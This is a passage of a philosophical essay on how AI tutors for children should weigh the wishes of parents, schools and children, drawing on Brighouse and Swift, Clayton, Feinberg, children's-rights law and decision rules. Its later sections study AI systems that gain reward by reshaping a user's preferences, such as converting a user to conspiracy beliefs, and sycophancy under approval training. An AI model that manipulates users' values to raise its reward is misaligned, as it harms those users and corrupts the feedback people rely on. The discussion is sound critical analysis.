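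The review of *Family Values* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds an ambiguity in the test. Brighouse and Swift sometimes protect activities that are necessary to the relationship and sometimes those that contribute most to it. An activity is either necessary or not, but how much it contributes is a matter of degree and would have to be weighed against the inequality the activity causes. Half an hour of homework together is hardly necessary to Leah's relationship with her mother, though it may help the relationship a lot.

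Neither reading gives much support to parents' control of software settings. Swift notes that choosing a school is not the kind of spontaneous contact that families need freedom for, and the same is true of ticking a box that changes a tutor's lessons. Caleb learns something about who his parents are if they tell him over supper why they believe in creation, but not if the tutor simply skips evolution, since he may never find out that they were involved.

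### Clayton's stricter view and a reply

Matthew Clayton (2013), in *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing*, argues that parents should not enrol their children in any controversial conception of the good life. Enrolment includes baptising a child, or encouraging her to pray or believe, with the aim of making her a member of the faith. In his view, atheists who bring up a child to reject religion also enrol her, as do parents who steer a child towards a disputed ideal of sexuality or work.

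Clayton starts from a view that many liberals hold about the state. Because people do not choose the state they are born under, and it can force them to do things, it should act on principles that citizens of any religion can accept and should not promote one way of life, even a better one. Clayton observes that children do not choose their families either, and that parents also force them to do things and have an enormous effect on what they come to value. A young child has no considered convictions for her parents to override, but she will have some later and can then look back on how her parents treated her.

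Clayton argues that parents have a strong reason to avoid an upbringing their child will later reject on reflection. They cannot predict which religious views she will hold as an adult, so enrolling her in any religion risks that rejection. They can bring her up adequately without doing so, by developing her ability to decide how to live and her sense of justice. In *Independence for Children*, Clayton (2025) restates the ideal as an upbringing guided by reasons that children can later accept, whatever religious or ethical values they then hold.

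A grown child might also complain that her parents did not enrol her in a religion. Clayton could answer that she can still join it at 30, whereas someone who was enrolled cannot have a different childhood. But someone who joins at 30 has also missed something she cannot get back, such as having known the religion's songs all her life.

Sabine Hohl (2025), in *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children*, offers a reply that keeps much of Clayton's concern. Clayton compares a young child to a patient in a coma, whose nose a surgeon should not reshape without asking. Hohl objects that children are awake. They form their values while they are still learning to reason, and they ask questions and argue back. She therefore separates trying to influence a child's values, which is permissible, from trying to control them, which is not. Parents may try to persuade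 their child that veganism is right, for instance, if they meet five conditions:

- They encourage questions and reflection.
- They describe the views truthfully.
- They do not punish disagreement.
- They do not make the child display agreement.
- They respect values other than their own.

They must also make sure that people outside their control have a significant influence on the child.

Hohl's account fits ordinary family life better than Clayton's because it lets parents argue for what they believe. But it does less to protect a six-year-old, who may agree with her father just to please him. Hohl recognises this imbalance of power, so she requires outside influences, which could include an AI tutor. A setting that lets parents decide what the tutor says about a disputed question would remove that influence and present the parents' view as if it came from someone else.

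### What the law gives parents

Human-rights law gives parents more say over their children's education than Clayton would, but less than many parents suppose. Article 26(3) of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives them "a prior right to choose the kind of education" their children receive. The same article requires education to aim at the full development of the human personality and at respect for human rights, so parents may choose only among kinds of education that do this. The Declaration is not a treaty, and parents cannot enforce it directly in court.

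Article 2 of the First Protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights binds the United Kingdom and the other countries that have ratified it. It first sets out a right that belongs to the child, forbidding the state to deny anyone an education. It then requires the state to respect parents' right to ensure that education and teaching are "in conformity with their own religious and philosophical convictions". The United Kingdom accepted this second duty only so far as it is compatible with efficient instruction and reasonable public spending.

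Two judgments of the European Court of Human Rights show how far the duty goes. In *Kjeldsen, Busk Madsen and Pedersen v. Denmark* (1976), parents objected to compulsory sex education in state schools. The court found no violation, because a state may teach things that parents dislike if it does so in an objective, critical and pluralistic way and does not try to indoctrinate pupils. In *Campbell and Cosans v. United Kingdom* (1982), two mothers in Scotland won their case over corporal punishment. The court explained that a conviction, unlike a mere opinion, has to be serious, coherent, and compatible with human dignity and the child's own right to education. Most preferences about homework would fall well short of this standard.

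American parents won a larger concession in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until 16, and a county court fined three Amish fathers five dollars each for keeping their children, aged 14 and 15, at home after the eighth grade. The fathers believed that high school would draw the children into a worldly way of life and endanger their salvation. The Supreme Court ruled for them under the First Amendment's protection of religious exercise. It gave weight to the long history of self-sufficient Amish communities and to the practical training the children received at home, and it judged that another year or two of school would add little. A purely personal or philosophical objection to schooling would not have been enough. The Court's reasoning resembles Galston's, since it required the state to justify its interference and found that the state had not done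 so.

Justice William Douglas dissented in part. He agreed with the result in the case of Frieda Yoder's father, because Frieda had testified that her own religious beliefs were against going to high school. The children of the other two fathers had not testified, and Douglas objected that the court was deciding their futures without finding out what they wanted. One of them, he said, might hope to become a pianist or an astronaut. The majority answered that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents, not the children, and that there was no evidence that the children and their parents disagreed. This was a reasonable answer to the legal question, but it did not address Douglas's objection, because nobody had asked the other children in court.

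### What parents choose in practice

If parents deserve authority because they know what is good for their child, it matters whether they can recognise good teaching. The economists Abdulkadiroglu, Pathak and colleagues investigated this in *Do Parents Value School Effectiveness?* (2020). Applicants to New York City's public high schools rank up to 12 choices, and a central system assigns the places. The economists used the rankings to measure which schools families preferred. They then estimated how much each school improved its pupils' test scores and their chances of graduating and going to college, adjusting for differences between the pupils at each school, including differences reflected in their rankings.

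Families preferred schools whose pupils already had high attainment. This was a reasonable choice, because those schools also tended to be more effective. However, after accounting for pupils' attainment, the economists found that a school's effectiveness made no difference to families' preferences. If two schools admitted equally able pupils and one got many more of them to graduate, these results suggest that it would be no more popular than the other. Families also did not favour schools that were an especially good match for their own child.

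Parents may have wanted effective schools but been unable to identify them, because published results reflect both the quality of the teaching and the ability of the pupils admitted. They may also have cared about classmates for other reasons, such as safety or friendship. The lists do not show which explanation applies, and some of the choices will have been the teenagers' own. Either way, a school in this system could attract more applicants by recruiting stronger pupils than by teaching better.

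Companies that sell tutors to parents may face a similar temptation. An advertisement showing pupils from a famous school might win more customers than a careful trial, in which case high sales would be weak evidence that the tutor teaches well. Parents' choices would still be useful evidence about other things, such as whether the tutor causes arguments at bedtime.

### Leaving out evolution

Expressive liberty is the best argument Caleb's parents have. Their belief in creation is a serious conviction, and a European court might well recognise it as one. Their knowledge of Caleb helps them less, because they can use it to predict that the topic will upset him but not to settle whether whales descended from land animals. As trustees, they would have to show that the omission is good for Caleb. It would leave him without a theory on which much of biology depends and less able to judge for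 himself a question that matters greatly to his family. Galston also recognises these developmental interests, and a state could appeal to them to justify teaching evolution in school. English law already lets parents withdraw a child from religious education and, in most cases, from sex education, but not from science in the national curriculum.

Clayton acknowledges that evolution is an awkward case for his theory. If teachers must not take sides on questions that divide society, they might have to stay neutral about evolution in a country where many people reject it. One reply that fits his theory is that evolution is a claim about what happened, not an ideal of how to live. He also wants every child to acquire the ability to decide for themselves, and weighing evidence is part of that ability.

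How the tutor responds when the subject comes up also matters. Caleb might read a passage about whales and ask why their flippers contain finger bones. With evolution switched off, the tutor would have to change the subject, tell him that his parents have ruled the topic out, or give him a false explanation. A false explanation would violate Hohl's condition of truthfulness, and changing the subject would hide from him that there was anything to ask about. If his parents kept him out of a lesson instead, he would at least know he had missed it and could ask Leah about it.

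A tutor that a school provides should not offer this setting. It could instead give Caleb the scientific explanation and let his parents add a suggestion that he talk to them about what they believe. The case is less clear if the family buys a tutor for use at home and Caleb learns about evolution at school, because the omission then does less harm.

### Four hours a day

If Leah gets home at four and stops for an hour to eat, four hours of practice will end at nine. Over a school year of 190 days, the practice comes to 760 hours.

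Leah's mother can see whether Leah is coping, so her knowledge counts for something. She is less likely to know whether the third hour teaches Leah anything, which the tutor's record of Leah's mistakes could help to show. Expressive liberty gives the mother some support if hard work is part of how she believes people should live, since Hohl includes a doctrine that prizes effort among the conceptions of the good that parents may hold. But a wish for a place at a particular sixth form is an ambition for Leah and does not have the same standing.

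As a trustee, Leah's mother also has to consider what the four hours would replace. The quality of childhood is one of the five interests that Brighouse and Swift list, and Leah would lose most of her time with friends and much of her time with her mother. Preparation for adult life cannot justify all of that loss. Clayton points out that a person needs enough reasoning and knowledge to run her own life, and that being a better mathematician than someone else does not make her more independent. Leah does not yet understand ratio, so she has good reason to practise, but half an hour on equivalent fractions might do more for her than four hours of test questions. Some of her gain from the extra hours would also be a loss to other applicants for the same places.

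A few long evenings before an exam would be different from a year of them. The company could set a daily maximum that parents can lower but not raise, and let a teacher approve short exceptions. If Leah's mother wanted the tutor to switch off at eight, she would have a strong case on any of the three grounds, since she knows when Leah is tired, the evening is part of family life, and Leah needs the sleep. Whoever approves an exception should ask Leah first, for the reason Douglas gave. She knows what the third hour is like, though at 12 she need not have the final say.

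## What it means to aim at the child's own flourishing

Leah's parents must use their authority for her good, and her school would say that it bought the tutor for the same reason. Both need some idea of what is good for her. Flourishing means a life going well for the person who lives it, in childhood and afterwards, but philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. The British philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), sorted their answers into three kinds, each of which would lead to a different tutor: pleasure, the satisfaction of preferences, and a list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them.

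### Pleasure, preferences and a list of goods

Hedonists hold that a life goes better the more pleasure and the less suffering it contains. A tutor built on this view would give weight to Leah's misery at nine in the evening, which a test-score objective leaves out. It might end the session or switch to problems she enjoys. A careful hedonist would want the tutor to look further ahead, since understanding ratio could spare her years of embarrassment. But the developer can find out how Leah feels tonight but not how she will feel at 40, so training would favour the pleasant evening.

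Hedonism would have a problem even if the developer could predict the future. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. He expected most people to refuse a lifetime in it because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had done them. A tutor would be doing something similar on a small scale if it told Leah she had mastered ratio when she had not. Hedonists can reply that such lies are usually discovered, as this one would be when Leah took the end-of-year test. But that is only a reason to avoid lies that will be discovered, and most parents would want the tutor to tell Leah the truth even if she would never find out.

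The simplest tutor built to satisfy preferences would give Leah the answer to problem four because she asked for it. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) links training on people's approval to sycophancy, where an AI tends to affirm users' beliefs and mirror their feelings because doing so earns a higher reward. The paper treats sycophancy as a particular risk for the young, who need some difficulty to develop resilience and self-control.

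Philosophers who defend the preference view usually count only what a person would want if she were calm and well informed. An informed Leah might ask for help with equivalent fractions. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to adults in *Position*. They want companies to offer an optional mode that aims at long-term well-being instead of approval of the next reply. Its designers would have to decide how far ahead to measure well-being, whose interests to count, and what role the assistant should play.

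Informed preferences are harder to identify in a child. Leah has never studied algebra, so she has no settled view of it. The developer has to imagine what she would want after studying it, and that would depend on the education she received. Some of her present preferences may also result from unfair treatment. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites feminist and critical race scholars who argue that unequal power shapes what people want from work and how far they speak up for themselves. If Leah has decided that mathematics is not for girls like her, a tutor that followed her preference would help make it permanent.

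An objective list avoids this difficulty. It might include knowledge, friendship, achievement, play, health and control over one's own life. Understanding ratio and getting enough sleep would then be good for Leah even if she never cared about them. A tutor built on such a list would tell her the truth, go back to fractions, and stop in time for her to message a friend. This sounds sensible partly because whoever writes the list can put sensible things on it. The list also provides no way to weigh sleep against fractions. And if Leah became an outstanding mathematician who hated every day of it, her achievement and knowledge would still count as good for her. Some philosophers therefore count a good only if the person comes to care about it. That protects an adult quite well, but a tutor can influence what a child comes to care about.

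A developer can help Leah without settling the whole dispute, because on all three views she is probably better off if she understands fractions, gets enough sleep and does not come to dread the subject. The choice between the views matters most when a false belief would please her, or when she does not want something that would do her good.

### Six capacities, and goods that belong to childhood

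A list made for people who run schools appears in the work of Brighouse, Ladd and colleagues (2018), in *Educational Goods*. The four authors are two social scientists and two philosophers, Brighouse and Swift, whose account of parents' authority depends on the interests of the child. By educational goods they mean the knowledge, skills and attitudes that children develop for their own benefit and for other people's. A summary of the book that Brighouse and colleagues published in 2020 names six capacities that these goods should support. The examples from Leah's life are invented:

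- Economic productivity: she can price a job and do it well enough for someone to pay her.
- Personal autonomy: she can weigh up an apprenticeship against sixth form and reach her own decision.
- Democratic competence: she can tell what an opinion poll does and does not establish.
- Healthy personal relationships: she can fall out with a friend and make it up.
- Regarding others as moral equals: she does not look down on classmates who are slower than she is.
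- Personal fulfilment: she finds something absorbing, such as playing the drums, and gets better at it.

The list overlaps with the OECD's five competencies but includes paid work as a separate item. Aiming at capacities also limits what a school or a tutor has to achieve. Nobody can guarantee Leah good friendships at 40, but adults can help her learn to listen and apologise. The claim is only that the capacities tend to support flourishing, both hers and other people's. Leah may lose something by regarding others as equals, for instance if it stops her from taking an unfair advantage. An objective built on all six capacities is therefore slightly wider than her own good.

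Brighouse and colleagues put childhood goods in a separate category. These are experiences and freedoms that make childhood a distinct phase of life. In Kappan, an American education magazine, they give play, wonder and naive curiosity as examples. These may help a child later, but they want schools to value them for their own sake as well.

The separate category matters because preparation could otherwise justify almost any use of a child's time. If play were valuable only for the social skills it builds, a school could replace it with any course that built them faster. In *Emile* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau criticized education that sacrifices the present to an uncertain future, at a time when many children did not live to adulthood. Most now do, but someone who lives to 80 still spends about a fifth of her life under 16, and those years count towards how well her life goes.

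This affects how to judge the four hours of practice a day that Leah's mother wanted. If the objective includes only capacities, those hours are a loss only if something else would have built capacities faster. If it also includes childhood goods, an afternoon Leah spends building a dam in a stream has value even if she learns nothing from it. A tutor cannot supply much of this itself, but it can finish lessons quickly, and when she asks why an hour has sixty minutes, it can let her guess for a while before telling her about the Babylonians.

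### Feinberg's open future

Another approach is to leave the choice of goods to Leah and focus on keeping her choices available. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed this in a 1980 essay, calling it the child's right to an open future. *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (Millum, 2014) sets out Feinberg's reasoning in detail. Adults and children share some rights, such as the right not to be assaulted, but only adults hold others, such as the right to practise a religion of their choice. Feinberg argued that others must save these adult rights for a child until she can use them, and he called them rights-in-trust. For example, a two-month-old baby cannot walk down a street, but someone who cut off her legs would violate in advance her right to do so.

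As Millum reconstructs it, the argument starts from the premise that nobody else may choose a woman's work or religion for her without a very strong justification. A girl who grows into an autonomous adult will have the same protection, so it is wrong to make the choice for her now by raising her in a way that leaves her only one option.

Millum thinks the last step is invalid because respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what she decides now. If a man agrees today to lend his pen, it makes no difference that he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. A small child is not yet autonomous, so there is no decision of hers to respect. Millum also finds the comparison with the baby misleading, because cutting off a baby's legs is already an assault and destroys her capacity to walk, whereas a narrow schooling removes only some options.

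A defender of the right to an open future could answer that people can wrong someone long before the harm arrives, as when a man sets a trap that will go off in ten years. Millum can agree that setting the trap is wrong without accepting a special right. In *No right to an open future*, he argues that the justified claims people make in the name of this right rest on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. Leah has an interest in having good choices at 18, and that interest is enough to make it wrong to give her an education that leaves her with none.

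A more familiar objection is that no upbringing keeps every option open. A child can't spend the same hours on both the violin and gymnastics. Millum imagines a sect that admits only people baptised as infants. A father who declines to have his daughter baptised closes that option to her for good, but it is hard to believe he has violated her rights. If keeping options open also meant providing the means to pursue them, it would be ruinously expensive, since every child would have to be given the means to publish a newspaper in case she later wanted to.

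Feinberg sometimes wrote of keeping as many options open as possible, but elsewhere he asked only that "certain key options" stay open. Most philosophers who cite him take the second view and ask for a reasonable range of options. Millum finds that sensible but points out that it loses the advantage of Feinberg's method. An adult's right to choose her work protects beekeeping as much as medicine, so we can't use it to identify the key options. Somebody has to judge which options are valuable, and that leads back to something like a list of goods.

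More options are not always better. If a tutor gave Leah ten weeks of each of twelve languages, she would have many to choose from but wouldn't be able to speak any of them. Some good lives also depend on an early commitment, as a dancer's usually does. The best reply is that an open future needs options worth having, the ability to judge between them, and a chance to change course. Leah could train seriously as a dancer at 12 if she also learned to read well and could stop when she wanted to. On this reading, a developer should worry most about gaps that are hard to repair later. Leah can take up Spanish at 25 if she misses a term of it now, but if she never understands equivalent fractions, she will struggle with most of the mathematics that follows, and many courses and jobs require a pass in mathematics.

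Feinberg himself applied the right quite gently. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, was surprised that Feinberg did not think the Yoder judgment was mistaken. Feinberg accepted Justice Byron White's view that two more years at school made little difference to the Amish children's interests but might be crucial to their community's survival. Bandman asks how many pupils who leave after the eighth grade ever go back. If few do, those two years may determine what comes after. He would replace the right to an open future with a right to develop, which includes care and enlightenment as well as freedom.

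*The Trust Model of Children's Rights* (Pike, 2020) observes that it is unclear who grants a moral trust or how the trustee is chosen. A pension fund has a document that answers both questions, but there is none for Leah's future. If her tutor's maker announced that it was a trustee of her choices, nobody would know from that what the maker had to do.

The right to an open future does not rule out influencing what a child wants, and this gap matters even more for an AI tutor. The right is modelled on adult freedoms, and Millum notes that an adult's freedom to choose does not stop other people from trying to influence what she wants. He agrees that brainwashing a child wrongs her, because it damages her ability to think. But a tutor could equip Leah to become an engineer, a nurse or a historian, and still praise engineering so steadily that she never considered the other two, even though all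 three options remained open to her.

### Levinson's case for autonomy, and whose ideal it is

Meira Levinson's *The Demands of Liberal Education* (1999) makes autonomy the main aim of schooling. She defines autonomy as the capacity to form and revise preferences in the light of values one has examined, with some openness to criticism. Free societies depend on citizens who have this capacity, and children do not develop it unaided. Parents can pass on only what they know, and some want to keep rival views out. Levinson argues that the state should therefore require an education for autonomy, even if the parents and the child object. Children who receive this education can still adopt their parents' values later, but without it they may never get the chance to question them.

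Levinson would provide education for autonomy in schools that are common to all children and detached from the values of any one community, while parents give the child a secure culture at home. The Dutch philosopher Doret de Ruyter shared her enthusiasm for autonomy but doubted that detached schools were the only way to achieve it. A religious school that welcomes questions might do more for a child than a secular one that her family resents.

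Other critics reject the aim itself. Suppose Leah, at 18, turns down a university place to stay in her town and look after her grandmother. A tutor whose objective was individual achievement would count her as a failure, while her family might think she had turned out exactly as they hoped. In *Educational goods and values*, Brighouse, Ladd and colleagues (2016) introduce their framework by referring to values commonly held in Western countries, which gives the objection some support.

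Levinson can respond to part of the objection by saying that Leah's choice is autonomous if she knew what she was giving up. The six capacities include healthy personal relationships, so both theories can take the grandmother into account. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) cites international surveys of flourishing that find patterns shared across cultures, such as the importance of social connection. But the surveys also find trade-offs that vary with context, so agreement on what a flourishing life includes does not settle how much of each thing it should contain.

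A community that prizes obedience has a stronger objection. Some of its children will leave if they learn to compare ways of life, and no list of goods makes up for that loss. But the community bears that loss, and the objective is Leah's good. It is hard to argue that she would be better off if she couldn't consider leaving.

### The Convention on the Rights of the Child

Every member of the United Nations except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989), though many with reservations. Because governments with very different traditions have accepted the treaty, relying on it offers some protection against the charge of cultural bias. Four of its articles are directly relevant to what an educational AI should aim at.

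Article 3 makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children by courts, legislatures, administrative authorities and welfare institutions. Since they are only "a" primary consideration, a ministry may also consider cost, but it may not treat Leah's interests as an afterthought. The article does not define best interests, so hedonists and their critics could still disagree about what they are.

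Under Article 5, states must respect parents' right and duty to guide their child in using her rights, in a way that fits her "evolving capacities". Guidance that suits a 6-year-old may be wrong for a 16-year-old. This suggests that the settings on Leah's tutor should change as she gets older. Her mother might see a summary of every session now, but only a termly report when Leah is 16.

Article 12 gives a child who can form her own views the right to express them in all matters that affect her. Adults must give those views due weight according to her age and maturity, but she does not get a veto. A button for rating each reply does not meet this standard, because a developer can use the ratings to raise approval without anyone considering what Leah thinks. Someone with the power to change the tutor would have to ask her, listen and explain what they decided. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic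 AI* (2026) interprets the right to participate as covering decisions about how AI systems are designed and governed. Sigalapalli et al. (2026), in *ChildAI-Gov*, report that regulation tends to treat children as people to protect, so rules implement their right to participate less fully than their safety. This is so even though the United Nations committee that oversees the Convention has explained, in its General Comment No. 25, how children's rights apply to digital technology.

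Under Article 29, education should aim to develop the child's personality, talents and abilities "to their fullest potential". It should also teach respect for human rights, for the child's parents, for her own culture and others, and for the natural environment, and prepare her for responsible life in a free society. These aims are much broader than raising test scores. Read literally, though, the first has the same problem as the fully open future, because Leah does not have time to develop every talent she has. The article also has no rule for cases where respect for parents conflicts with preparation for a free society, as it might for Caleb.

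The Convention binds states, so it applies to a software company only through the laws and contracts that governments make. A developer can still use it as a minimum standard that most countries have endorsed. A tutor that kept Leah from forming her own views could not meet that standard, no matter how good her results were.

### When the tutor helps to form its own judge

Asking the person concerned may not settle these disputes. It does seem presumptuous to say that Leah's education was bad for her if she looks back at 25 and is glad of it. Bandman appeals to this kind of gratitude when he suggests that an Amish girl sent to high school might later thank the friend who insisted on it. But a girl kept on the farm might also thank her parents.

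The difficulty becomes acute when a developer turns later approval into an objective:

1. Nobody can observe flourishing directly, so the developer uses a proxy, which is how highly Leah rates her education at 25.
2. Her rating depends on what the education did for her and on the standards by which she judges it.
3. Several years with a tutor can change both.
4. Training favours whatever raises the rating, by either route.
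5. A high rating may therefore mean that the tutor educated Leah well, or that it produced an adult who approves of what she got.

Suppose a wide curriculum would make Leah an adult who values many interests, while years of exam practice, with constant praise for grades, would make her an adult who values grades. The table illustrates the problem with invented ratings, out of 10, that each of these adults would give to four possible educations.

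| Education | Rated by the Leah who values many interests | Rated by the Leah who values grades |
|---|---|---|
| No tutor | 5 | 5 |
| Help with fractions only | 6 | 6 |
| Wide curriculum | 7 | 4 |
| Exam practice | 3 | 9 |

Only one of these adults will ever exist. The developer would get a 7 after the wide curriculum and a 9 after the exam practice, so exam practice comes out better by this measure. Leah would give the 9 sincerely, but the 3 in the bottom row would never appear in the data, because the person who would have given it would never have been formed.

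In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem mathematically. The usual model of training has a single reward function, a rule that scores every action in every situation. They instead use a separate reward function for each state of mind the person could be in, and let the system's actions change that state. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Leah's case is ambiguous because each adult she could become prefers the education that formed her.

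In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who does not want to see them. He scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, who scores each later one at +100. If the system adds up his scores as they come in, converting him gives the higher total from the third step onwards. They also prove a more general result for simple cases where a person has two possible states of mind and cannot change back. If the person's average score after the change would be higher than the best average available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

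No company will wait 13 years for Leah's verdict, but a survey at the end of Year 8 has the same problem, because by then the tutor has had months to teach her what to expect from a tutor. Shortening the period over which a system collects reward helps in some ways, since the system has less time to change the person and benefit from the change. But flattery can work within a single reply, and a short period can hide harms that a longer one would reveal. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the viewer's trust later.

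They then compare eight objectives, which differ in whose judgement counts. Most of them resemble something that developers or philosophers have already proposed.

| Whose judgement counts | What this could mean for Leah | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Her own at each moment | The tutor makes her easier to please | Rewards influence over her wants |
| Her own at the end | Only her verdict at 25 matters | Ignores every earlier objection |
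| Her own at the start | Her tastes at 12 become the permanent standard | Blocks growth and can still lead to a life she dislikes |
| That of the people she would have become without the tutor | The tutor serves the wants she would have had anyway | Gives up on improving her wants |
| Her own at each moment, with any change to how her wants would have developed forbidden | The tutor may hardly teach | Often permits only inaction |
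| Her own about the next moment only | The tutor hands over the answer | Flattery still pays |
| One judgement fixed in advance as correct | The tutor serves, say, a well-informed adult Leah | Somebody has to choose it |
| That of every person she could become | The tutor helps with fractions | May leave nothing that all of them accept |

Carroll and colleagues say that the usual method of training language models on human ratings is close to the second row, because raters judge a reply after it has affected them. The third row is not the safest, although it appears to be. They follow Parfit in describing a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who will hate the life once he has it. A system designed to serve his first ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

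Their own proposal is the last row. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if it scores at least as high as no intervention under every reward function the person could come to have. Among such policies, they choose one that cannot be improved for one possible self without making it worse for another. In Leah's table, exam practice fails because one possible adult self rates it 3 but rates having no tutor 5. The wide curriculum also fails, because the other adult self rates it 4. Only help with fractions passes, with a 6 from both. Clayton's standard for parents, that the child can later accept her upbringing, has much the same structure.

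The result is safe but rather overcautious. Most people would not drop history and music just because one possible Leah would have found them a waste of time. Carroll and colleagues accept that their proposal is conservative. They also assume that someone knows all the possible reward functions and what "no intervention" would look like, but "no intervention" is hard to define for a girl who has to go to school anyway.

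A different repair is to count Leah's approval only after she has seen the alternatives. She might first visit other schools, read what their pupils did all day and talk to people who thought her own education poor. If her 9 depended on not knowing what she had missed, it might drop to 6, and the wide curriculum would win with 7. This repair helps when her approval rests on ignorance, but much less when the tutor has changed what she values, because she would then see the other school's music room as a waste of time. It also matters who picks the alternatives, since a company could arrange for her to visit only bad schools.

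The repair works better if it starts earlier. If teachers and friends whom the company does not control show Leah other ways of learning at 12 and 14, those experiences help form the standards she will later judge by. Hohl's requirement that people outside the parents' control influence a child would apply to a tutor for the same reason.

If a pupil regrets their education even though the tutor had years to win them over, that is strong evidence against the tutor, and a developer should investigate it. But complaints shouldn't be the only feedback a developer uses. Pupils who are taught to criticise will also complain more, so training a tutor to minimise complaints would discourage the ability to criticise, which is what makes the complaints worth hearing.

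None of these repairs makes approval safe to maximise. It is more useful as evidence that people collect separately and never feed into the reward. Rules about how a tutor may influence a child can also help. Millum sees nothing wrong with putting someone off whisky by explaining the evidence on cancer, but he objects to hypnotising him without his consent. A tutor could likewise give Leah reasons to like mathematics and show her good examples of it, without using guilt or flattery. *Constructive Alignment* adds that designers are responsible for the interactions through which people form preferences, as well as for the results. Carroll and colleagues do not think systems can avoid influencing people altogether, and they name educational assistants among those whose main value may lie in influencing people for the better.

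### Two proposals from 2026

In their workshop paper *An emancipatory vision for designing (generative) AI for learner flourishing*, Prieto and Dimitriadis (2026) propose tutors that influence learners less over time. They criticise developers for assuming that a system should accompany the learner permanently, and they compare good support to psychotherapy, which succeeds when the client no longer needs it. Their ten design principles include withdrawing help as the learner becomes able to work alone (support fading), directing learners away from the screen towards other people, and not letting the system pose as a person. They also want schools and families to be able to add modules with different values and theories of teaching.

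Under these principles, Leah's tutor might explain equivalent fractions, suggest that she and Caleb work through the ratio problems on paper, and count it as a success if she used the tutor less often in March than in January. A manager who tracks usage would be unhappy with that result. It would also limit the approval problem, because a tutor that Leah uses less has less time to shape the person who will judge it.

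The paper proposes trying a minimal version in real classrooms, measuring several outcomes both immediately and later, and aiming for good enough results on all of them rather than the best possible result on one. It calls the overall vision embryonic and acknowledges that it has no concrete technique for resolving conflicts between values, no finished examples of such a system, and no established way to measure flourishing for a group or a society. It also starts from a doubtful suggestion that the more agency people give their tools, the less they keep for themselves. A tutor that independently notices Leah's trouble with fractions may leave her able to do more on her own.

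Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, have a wider aim. They argue that AI safety work has concentrated on preventing harm, as psychology once concentrated on illness, and that a system can avoid every known harm without doing anyone much good. Their proposal, positive alignment, would keep the safety work and add flourishing as a technical target. They suggest that a system aimed at helping people live well might avoid faults such as sycophancy without a separate fix for each. They support this possibility by analogy with findings that positive psychology can reduce psychiatric symptoms.

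They do not claim to offer a full solution and leave much of the work of defining and testing the target to future research. They also warn that a system built to promote flourishing can become paternalistic if it contains hidden values and presents its nudges as kindness. To prevent this, they say users and communities should choose the goals themselves. An adult may authorise a system to hold her to her long-term aims, which they contrast with experts imposing aims on her.

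This safeguard is weakest for a child. Leah can use it for small things, such as agreeing on Monday that the tutor should refuse to give her answers on Tuesday night. But she cannot meaningfully authorise a programme that will run until she is 18 and influence what she wants by then. If the choice passes to "communities" instead, her parents, her school and the government could each claim to be the community that speaks for her.

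## Deciding when institutions, parents and children want different things

Leah's school, her mother and Leah may each have a fair claim on her tutor and still want it to do different things. The school could use one of four rules to decide: add up weighted scores, set minimum standards and choose among the options that meet them, rank the claims in strict order, or give each party authority over its own domain.

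Suppose the school is replacing its tutor and has three designs to choose from. The drill tutor sets questions like those in the end-of-year test and repeats each type until pupils get it right. The inquiry tutor gives pupils open problems, such as how to share a prize fairly, and follows up the questions they ask. The parent-directed tutor lets each family choose the order of topics, the pace and the length of sessions. A panel of teachers, parents and pupils scores each design out of 10 (the scores are invented).

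| Design | Attainment | Fit with parents' wishes | Child's flourishing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drill | 9 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Inquiry | 5 | 5 | 8 | 18 |
| Parent-directed | 6 | 9 | 4 | 19 |

### Adding weighted scores

If the three outcomes count equally, the parent-directed tutor wins by a point. Adding is useful because every claim has some influence on the result, and a large gain for one party can make up for a small loss to another. Anyone who dislikes the result can also see the weights and argue about them.

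But the result is sensitive to the weights. If flourishing counts double, inquiry wins with 26, against 23 for parent-directed and 21 for drill, and if attainment counts double, drill wins with 27. Inquiry already takes the lead once flourishing counts for more than 1.25 times as much as each of the other outcomes, and drill once attainment counts for more than about 1.33 times as much. Few people could say whether a child's flourishing matters 1.2 or 1.3 times as much as her parents' wishes, so a head teacher who had already chosen a design could easily find plausible weights to support it.

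Adding the scores also lets large enough gains on some measures outweigh any loss on another. A tutor that scored 10 for attainment, 10 for parents' wishes and 0 for flourishing would total 20, which is higher than all three designs.

### Setting floors and then choosing

A floor is a minimum level on one outcome that may not be traded for gains on another. If the school sets a floor of 5 for flourishing, it rules out the drill and parent-directed options, leaving only inquiry. Adding a floor of 6 for attainment rules out inquiry too, so the school has nothing to buy.

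An empty list can help the developer see what to fix. Suppose the developer adds ten minutes of fractions practice to each inquiry session, and the panel rescores the design at 6, 5 and 7. The design now meets both floors, but its total is still 18, so a school that only added up scores would have seen no improvement.

Floors suit outcomes where falling short does damage that is hard to repair, such as lost sleep or never learning to read well. They protect a child from an arrangement that benefits everyone else at her expense. But they are crude. The parent-directed tutor fails with a 4, and if the panel's scores could easily be off by a point, that failure is partly luck. A school may also set floors that no affordable tutor can meet, then quietly lower them as term approaches. To guard against this, it should also score the option of having no tutor, since a tutor that misses a floor may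 still be better for Leah than nothing.

A minimum standard gives a developer no reason to exceed it, and several designs may meet it. The school then needs another rule to choose among those designs. It could add up weighted scores, which is much less dangerous once the standard has ruled out the worst options.

### Ranking the claims in strict order

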